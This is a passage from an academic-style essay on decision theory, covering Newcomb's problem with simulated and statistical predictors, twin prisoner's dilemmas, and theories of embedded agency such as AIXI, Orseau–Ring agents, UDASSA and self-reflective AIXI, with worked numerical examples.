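Her best policy is always to go left, which earns $100. If she goes right with some probability r, the file rules out the $1,000, and she averages only $100(1 − r). But if she is certain to go left, she expects the file to show this, and under CDT she should then go right and collect the $1,000. Supposing that she is part of the host's procedure doesn't solve the problem, because the host never opens the file if she always goes left. CDT also rules out every other policy, since going right earns nothing once there is a chance that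 she will do it.

If the payment depended continuously on her policy, a very small chance of going right would still leave the payment close to $1,000. Going right occasionally would then be a better policy than always going left, and the conflict would disappear.

Cooper and colleagues prove that such problems exist for every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, an agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of her that has a chance of existing, and regard her own action as making that copy more likely to act the same way. Second, she must give no credence to positions that have no chance of occurring.

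For their positive results, they also assume that the agent and her dependants randomise independently at every decision point, and they show that this assumption is necessary too. The general programme therefore works when the dependence is smooth and the randomising is independent, but it cannot cover every case.

### Whose money does the simulation want?

All the calculations so far assume that a simulated woman cares about money she will never see. Neal stated this condition in 2006, suggesting that she might have sympathy for the real woman, or that both might intend the money for charity. If she wants money only for herself, one-boxing gains her nothing if she is simulated and still costs her $1,000 if she is real. If she considers the two equally likely, one-boxing has an expected value $500 lower than two-boxing, so CDT recommends two-boxing again.

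In the later paper, Neal calls such indifference bizarre. The simulated woman has almost the same thoughts as the real one and never knows that she is the simulation. Neal adds that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" and not about people who closely resemble her would have no reason to care about her own future self.

This may persuade some people to care about their simulations, but it doesn't help much as a defence of CDT, because a decision theory's advice is supposed to be based on what people want. A woman may care about her future self because it will continue her life, but feel nothing for a copy in a computer. If she follows CDT, she will two-box, and a predictor that simulates her will leave her with $1,000.

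The difficulty is plainer when the two prisoners are identical. Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of a woman whose thinking is entirely deterministic, then gives both women the prisoners' choice in identical rooms. Each wants the best result for herself alone, and neither knows whether she is the original. Under CDT, each gains 2 by defecting rather than cooperating, whichever woman she is, so her uncertainty makes no difference. Both defect and get 2 each. Yet they could not have chosen differently from each other, so the only possible results were 2 each if they defected and 3 each if they cooperated.

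Now suppose that both women care only about the original's payoff. Each gives probability 1/2 to being the original, in which case cooperating costs the original 2. If she is the copy, cooperating gains the original 3. Cooperating is therefore better by

1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 2 = 1/2,

and CDT recommends it. Uncertainty about who she is can make a follower of CDT cooperate if she and her twin want the same thing, but not if each is out for herself. Anyone who finds it absurd to defect against a perfect copy will find it absurd in both cases, so this uncertainty can't be the whole reason.

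Suppose one twin wears red shoes and the other blue, so each knows which twin she is. If the colour has no influence on their reasoning, their choices still match. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT may then reject the best policy if a twin considers only the positions that fit what she sees. They therefore allow her to give credence to positions where the observations are different. This restores the link between the twins, but it requires a woman who is looking at her red shoes to reason as if she might be wearing blue ones.

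### Predictors that only use statistics

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers rarely say how the predictor works. The 2026 paper considers a predictor that could exist today. This predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education and medical history, records how often the members of each category take one box, and predicts accordingly. It needs to be right only slightly more than half the time for EDT and CDT to disagree.

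Such a setup is not always a real Newcomb problem. In an example Neal takes from other writers, the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she says yes. She knows that nearly all such students two-box, so she can work out before she decides that the opaque box is empty, and she should take both boxes under EDT too. The theories disagree only if nothing she knows about herself changes her probability that the prediction is right. Neal argues that this condition is realistic for someone who doesn't know how people in her category usually choose.

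In these cases Neal recommends two-boxing, and defends it with a simpler problem in which everyone gets the same prediction. A woman learns that either 80 or 20 per cent of the people in her town would one-box. If the figure is 80 per cent, the predictor fills the opaque box for everyone, and if it is 20 per cent, for no one. She begins with even odds and considers herself typical. If she one-boxes, her probability that the box is full becomes

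(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

so EDT recommends one-boxing. But in either kind of town, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than their neighbours. The usual taunt against two-boxers, that they would be rich if they were so clever, has no force within the town.

A defender of EDT can reply by averaging over towns. If the two kinds of town are equally common and equally large, one-boxers receive $800,000 on average and two-boxers $201,000. Neal answers a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma by saying that nobody controls which group she belongs to. This doesn't settle the old dispute, but it makes it easier to see that one-boxers are richer on average because a larger share of them live in lucky towns, and that one woman's choice doesn't move her to another town.

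Neal extends this reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma and to voting. A partner who resembles a prisoner resembles other people of the same type just as much, so Neal compares the partner's choice to the town's prediction and recommends defecting. In the voting example, a conscientious woman supports the liberal candidate, although most conscientious people are conservative. She regards her decision to vote as a sign that other conscientious people will vote. Under EDT, staying at home may then be the right choice even if voting takes almost no effort, for the strange reason that her voting would be bad news for her candidate.

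Neal therefore disagrees with the general programme of Cooper and colleagues. They let a woman give some credence to being the prediction itself, even if nobody simulated her to make it, provided that it depends on her policy in the right way. On Neal's view, she knows she could not be a table of statistics, so she has no uncertainty about which she is to use in her decision. Neal's position is more natural if self-locating beliefs concern which thinker one is. GGT gives the higher ex ante value, but in a case like this its credences are hard to interpret as anything except weights in a calculation.

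Neal still thinks a predictor that is almost never wrong must simulate the person's thoughts. This is far beyond present technology, and a perfect copy may be impossible even in principle, because quantum physics rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state. If a close enough simulation is possible, and the simulated person cares about the real one, both EDT and CDT recommend one-boxing. An AI system that can't tell a simulated test from real use faces the same kind of decision.

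Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version. It recommends taking both boxes when the predictor uses statistics, and one box when the predictor runs a single accurate simulation. But this makes CDT's answer depend on whether the predictor's program is conscious. Neal concedes that, without a better understanding of consciousness, we can't rule out programs that model the woman too closely to count as statistics but have no experience of their own. In that case, a theory that rates her whole decision procedure might do better than CDT.

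A simulation might also be conscious but so crude that the simulated woman notices flaws in her surroundings. She would then know that she was simulated and should one-box, while the real woman, knowing that she was real, should two-box. The predictor would have wrongly predicted that the real woman would one-box, and she would go home with $1,001,000.

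## AIXI: a universal agent with no place in its own world-model

The woman in front of the two boxes can wonder whether she is the simulation, but AIXI cannot represent that question. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Although it can learn almost anything about the world it acts on, its computation takes place outside that world.

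### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step t, AIXI sends an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. An environment is a program, possibly with random steps, that reads the actions and returns the percepts. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every one that a program can describe. It gives environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is then

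ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), summed over all environments ν.

If AIXI's lifetime ends at step m, it chooses the action aₜ that achieves the maximum in

max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The maxima run over its present and later actions, and the sums run over the percepts that may follow each one.

Suppose only two environments are still possible. In one, which has a 10-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the other, which has a 12-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives the first environment a probability of 0.8. With three presses remaining, starting on the left has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, because AIXI would learn from a failure which button to use afterwards. Starting on the right has an expected total of only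 2.2. The real calculation covers infinitely many programs, and no computer can complete it.

In Savage's terms, the environment is the state and AIXI's plan for responding to percepts is the act. AIXI assigns probabilities to its percepts but not to its actions, which enter from outside through a channel that nothing in the environment can interfere with. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without believing that the game is simulating him.

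### What the channel leaves out

Suppose two copies of an AIXI-like agent play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each can consider the hypothesis that the other player's move always matches its own, because an environment receives the agent's action before it returns a percept. But the formula can represent this match only as an effect of the action. The agent might therefore learn to cooperate because it believes its move controls the other player's, when both moves come from the same calculation. AIXI also could not find an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses, because no environment on its list can carry out AIXI's own calculation.

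The same limit applies to an agent that runs in two rooms at once. A program can apply AIXI's action in both rooms, but only as an arbitrary law of that world, which takes extra bits to specify. AIXI also adds up only the rewards in its own stream of percepts, so the other copy's rewards don't count.

A more ordinary problem is damage to the agent's hardware. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them, and each time it would plan to behave properly. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) notes that AIXI also can't predict, even in principle, that people will update its code.

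Experience might teach AIXI about its hardware, as a defender could answer, but it can't teach AIXI about an act that destroys it the first time, since no percept follows. In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a character called Xia suggests a long course of barely safe modifications, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI can see its right arm slow down. This could teach AIXI a good deal about its arm.

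### Death as missing probability

The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability might represent death. This happens because some programs on AIXI's list stop producing percepts at some point, and no general method can identify and remove them all.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the agent has history h and takes action a, its probability of dying now is

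L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e.

An agent that receives no percept can't act again, because its policy is defined only for histories that end in a percept. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value as it would if the agent, instead of vanishing, entered a state with reward 0 forever. AIXI therefore implicitly assigns death a value of 0.

A small example from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows how much depends on this. Action 1 is safe and pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but half the time everything ends before the payment arrives. Payments count for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on. The two constant policies are worth

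always 1: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

always 2: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so the agent plays safe. Now subtract 3 from both rewards, which would change nothing in an ordinary decision problem. The safe policy is worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, because death still counts as 0 and has become the best thing that can happen. If the designer writes in a death state that pays −3 at every step, the dangerous policy is worth −7/3 and the agent plays safe again.

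Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it, as long as another action has an expected reward above 0. If all rewards are negative, it takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could make a machine destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but concede that a suicidal machine would also be risky.

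AIXI itself has to learn how dangerous its world is. For any risky environment, its list also includes a safe one that produces the same percepts, with the missing probability divided among them. Each time AIXI survives a risk, the safe version gains weight. If the risk is 10 per cent per step and the two versions start with equal weight, after 50 steps the odds favouring the safe one are 1 to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 194 to 1. If AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the danger tends to zero, whatever the true danger is.

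Martin and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect. But the same reasoning allowed the survivors of Russian roulette to infer that they probably had the safer gun. If the risky and the safe world are equally common, an agent that is still alive after 50 steps and concludes from its record that its world is safe is right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

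AIXI can become sure that it will live for ever and still allow that some actions would kill it. Suppose one action is always safe, another takes it over a cliff, and it never jumps. Nothing it sees then counts against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. It is sure of surviving only because it expects to keep taking the safe action.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt this interpretation because they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It may show only that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent could then value each policy by the worst continuation that the missing probability allows. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same value as treating the missing probability as death. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation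 gives a reward of −1 forever, so the agent has no reason to seek it. Ignorance seems the better interpretation when the missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output. It also removes the odd result that lowering every reward makes an agent suicidal, but it doesn't tell the agent which actions would really kill it.

### Actions as evidence about the agent

One way to make the agent part of its world is to let the same hidden facts influence both its actions and its percepts, so its own behaviour is evidence about those facts. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out what CDT and EDT recommend to such an agent when it makes several choices in a row.

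EDT has two sequential forms. In the action-conditioned form, the agent predicts its next percept from its history and its next action. In the policy-conditioned form, it predicts the next percept from its history and its plan for the rest of its life, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one sequential form, because a causal agent treats its future actions as interventions. These carry no evidence about hidden facts, so including them doesn't change the agent's prediction.

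Their example concerns a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has it with probability 1/2. A doctor can cure it for a fee of 4, and an untreated infection lowers the agent's payoff by 10. An agent who skips the doctor always meets a kitten if healthy, but only 20 per cent of the time if infected. Petting the kitten is worth 1. Infected agents pet it 80 per cent of the time, and healthy ones 20 per cent.

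Both kinds of evidential agent would leave the kitten alone, because not petting it is good news. An agent who sees a kitten and doesn't pet it has the parasite with probability

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.8) = 1/21.

They disagree about the doctor. The action-conditioned agent gives probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 2/5 to being infected and meeting no kitten, so skipping the doctor is worth

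2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3.

The doctor costs only 4, so it goes. The policy-conditioned agent already takes its plan to refuse the kitten as a sign of health. This lowers the 2/5 to 10/31, and skipping the doctor is worth

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5,

so it stays at home.

Both numbers are hard to trust. If all agents who reason this way leave kittens alone, whether or not they have the parasite, half of them still have it, and those who skip the doctor average −5. The probabilities don't fit the agent who is using them, which is the fault Demski found in the smoking lesion problem.

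The policy-conditioned form has another weakness. In the formal version of the story, the agent must answer yes or no a second time even if no kitten appears. That answer has no effect, and the model assigns each option a probability of 1/2. Suppose the model instead assigned one of them a probability of 1/100. If the agent planned to give that answer, the history with no kitten would look unlikely, and the value of skipping the doctor would rise to about −0.6. Everitt and colleagues consider a similar trick, in which an agent plans to do something improbable if it rains so as to make rain less likely. They reply that most such plans fail because the agent wouldn't carry them out once it was raining. But the agent would carry out this plan, because giving the unlikely answer wouldn't make it worse off.

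They also concede that none of their agents models itself completely. If an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own source code, the two moves must match. Their causal diagrams leave out this link because it is logical, not causal.

### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring go much further, in two stages. They first store the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can read and change both. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it actually gets. No agent can be the best in every environment in this setting, because for any agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other agent a reward of 1 at each step.

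In this version, a separate machine of unlimited power still runs the agent's code. In the final version, the environment runs it too. The agent is just a pattern of bits, πₜ at time t, and the value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · (γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)), summed over all patterns πₜ.

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns one pattern into the next, u is the utility function, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the starting pattern π₁ with the highest value among those of at most a given length.

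Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no maximum inside the sum. Whoever sets the agent's initial bits makes the only choice, and the environment determines what happens to them afterward. The formula therefore gives the ex ante value of a string of bits rather than of a policy. Orseau and Ring illustrate it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some of the agent's cells form a "heart", and utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives. The best starting pattern may have to detect and avoid other patterns that drift in from outside.

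Destruction and damage now need no special treatment, since they are just changes to bits. Copying needs none either, but someone must decide how to value it. For the woman whose button makes a duplicate, u could count one of them, both or their average. The formula works with any of these and doesn't determine which to use. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework allows people to ask. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they suspect that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

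In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the problems without offering a formula. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to understand. Alexei can be bigger than his game and need not think about himself, whereas Emmy is smaller than her world and has to model herself as part of it. They call agents like AIXI and Alexei "dualistic", and find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

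The later paper *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) keeps the boundary between agent and environment but allows it to be drawn in different places. It represents a choice as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's possible states as columns and a possible world in each cell. The same worlds may allow many such tables, so a department and the company it belongs to can both count as agents. Within each table, the agent is still separate from its environment and free to choose any row.

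### Finding the observer in a universe

Several proposals instead begin with a complete description of a universe and add instructions for finding an observer in it.

In 2010 Hutter proposed what he called observer localisation, which adds the length of the program for the universe to the length of the program that picks out your observations, and prefers the theory with the smallest total. The second length is needed because a short program can print every possible string of symbols, including a record of everything you have ever seen, yet is clearly not a good theory of your experience. Finding your record among all those strings takes about as many bits as writing it down, so that program loses its advantage. Only the shortest description counts, so a second copy of you makes no difference unless it is easier to find.

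Wei Dai and Hal Finney developed a related idea called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, then adds up the weights of all the programs that output a given experience. A typical such program describes a universe and then gives an address within it. Every copy of the experience has an address, so every copy adds some weight.

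How much it adds depends on how the addresses work. In the incubator, suppose an address is a room number that takes one bit whichever way the coin lands. Tails then has two addresses, each as short as the single address on heads, so heads gets probability 1/3. If an address only has to distinguish between the people who exist, it takes no bits on heads and one bit for each woman on tails, so heads gets probability 1/2.

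UDASSA gives a more attractive result in the presumptuous philosopher problem. If life is equally common in a small universe and a large one, the longer addresses in the large one cancel the effect of its extra people, and the odds stay roughly even. If two universes are the same size and one has more inhabited planets, the crowded one gains weight in proportion. UDASSA therefore keeps the part of Neal's conclusion that he defended with the plasma beings, but drops the preference for size alone. The drawback is that a person's weight depends on how easy she is to find, which seems irrelevant to what she should expect or how much she matters.

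Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, does not use addresses. The agent has beliefs about what the physical world is like and about what each program would output, and from these it works out which programs the world is running. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses sets of probability distributions and judges its options by the worst case. Its utility depends on which programs run and what they output. To rate a policy, it considers what would follow if its own program returned that policy, as an updateless agent does. A second exact copy of a program adds nothing by itself, because utility depends only on whether the world runs the program at all. The theory also rules out preferring that fewer programs run, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that some lives are bad enough to prevent.

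### Letting AIXI predict itself

A more direct repair keeps AIXI but has it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI, which applies the universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. A hypothesis that led it to expect an action gains weight when it takes that action, so joint AIXI reasons like an action-conditioned evidential agent.

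Researchers had generally assumed that this wouldn't work, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail in one of the simplest possible environments. The agent sends 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the rewards it receives falls to zero over time. The usual learning theorems don't apply because they require the data to come from something on the agent's list of hypotheses, and AIXI's own actions don't.

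If joint AIXI rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it does learn any deterministic environment, including this one. Without rescaling, it fails because it keeps assigning some probability to getting no reward at all, not because it expects the wrong reward. On the death interpretation, it always assigns some probability to dying, even though nothing in this environment can kill it. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the rescaled version also learns environments that involve chance. They chose the actions in their proof to make joint AIXI fail, and it might never choose those actions itself.

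The most complete fix makes the agent no harder to compute than the things it reasons about. It relies on a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. This lets agents of the same kind appear in one another's hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses the underlying difficulty, called the grain of truth problem. Each player in a game must assign some probability to what the others will actually do, even though they are all choosing their best responses to one another.

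*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with agents that have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. Each agent learns about the others by observing its own behaviour. A preference for short programs makes such an agent expect other agents to be like itself. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents needs about 2,000 bits for them, while a universe with two copies of the same agent needs little more than 1,000. In the prisoner's dilemma against its twin, the agent expects the twin to do as it does, so it cooperates.

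Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents settle into policies that are nearly the best by their own beliefs. This guarantee is limited because an agent gets little chance to correct its beliefs about actions it never takes.

Wyeth's version, self-reflective AIXI, chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones. This suits the robot in the radioactive building, which can learn from experience that it misbehaves in certain rooms and stay out of them. But it can also make an agent distrust itself for no good reason. In Wyeth's example, an agent on one island would prefer to be on another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 5, arriving 10 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that it would swim, it stays and never learns whether it would have. The absent-minded driver was in the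 same position when he left at the first exit because he expected to leave at the next.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself will act almost as well as possible. A note later added to the theorem says that the proof is broken and that the result is probably false as stated.

### Reasons to leave the agent outside

Wyeth nevertheless defends theories of actions as the practical place to start. For pure prediction, AIXI's method hardly depends on the programming language used to measure program length, because experience soon outweighs the difference. By contrast, the best starting pattern for Orseau and Ring's agent may be completely different in another kind of computer. AIXI's method also shows how an agent can learn whatever its designers left out, and programs that play games or control robots already use simplified forms of it. Wyeth thinks theories of policies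 do better only in the narrow range of cases where agents are simple programs that someone can clone perfectly.

This is a strong argument for someone who wants to build a working machine. It helps less with Beauty or the women in the incubator, whose problems lie inside that narrow range.

*Anthropics and Embedded Agency* defends the outside view on principle. Its perspective-based reasoning treats the first-person point of view as an axiom-like starting point that cannot be analysed further. On this account, neither "I am this person" nor "today is Monday" has a probability, and it is a mistake to mix reasoning from two perspectives. This leads to the double halfer's answer in Sleeping Beauty and to rejecting the doomsday argument. The post treats AIXI's separation from its environment as the same idea and argues that critics dismiss it too easily.

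Beauty may have to act on a question that supposedly has no answer. Suppose that at each waking someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if today is Monday. She can't say how likely that is, but she must still buy or refuse. She could use the ex ante value of buying at every waking. At price c, this policy gains 1 − c on heads and 1 − 2c on tails, an average of 1 − 3c/2, so she should pay up to £2/3. The view is therefore workable if she rates policies, but not if she rates single actions, because she has no probability of Monday to use in the calculation.

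By contrast, Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that the puzzles have nothing to do with observers. Suppose God flips a coin and makes one red ball on heads, or one red ball and a million blue ones on tails, and you wake in the dark holding one of them. Your uncertainty about the coin is the same as if God had made people in coloured jackets, and in both cases nobody has said how the ball or person was selected. Burock concludes that anyone who uses anthropic reasoning must either hold that observers are metaphysically special or admit there is no reason to favour one physical pattern over another.

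That may be right about belief. But in a decision, people differ from balls because they make choices, and this difference doesn't depend on any metaphysics. If a million people in blue jackets follow the same policy as the one in red, the policy takes effect a million and one times, and its value depends on what happens each time. The number of balls matters only as evidence.
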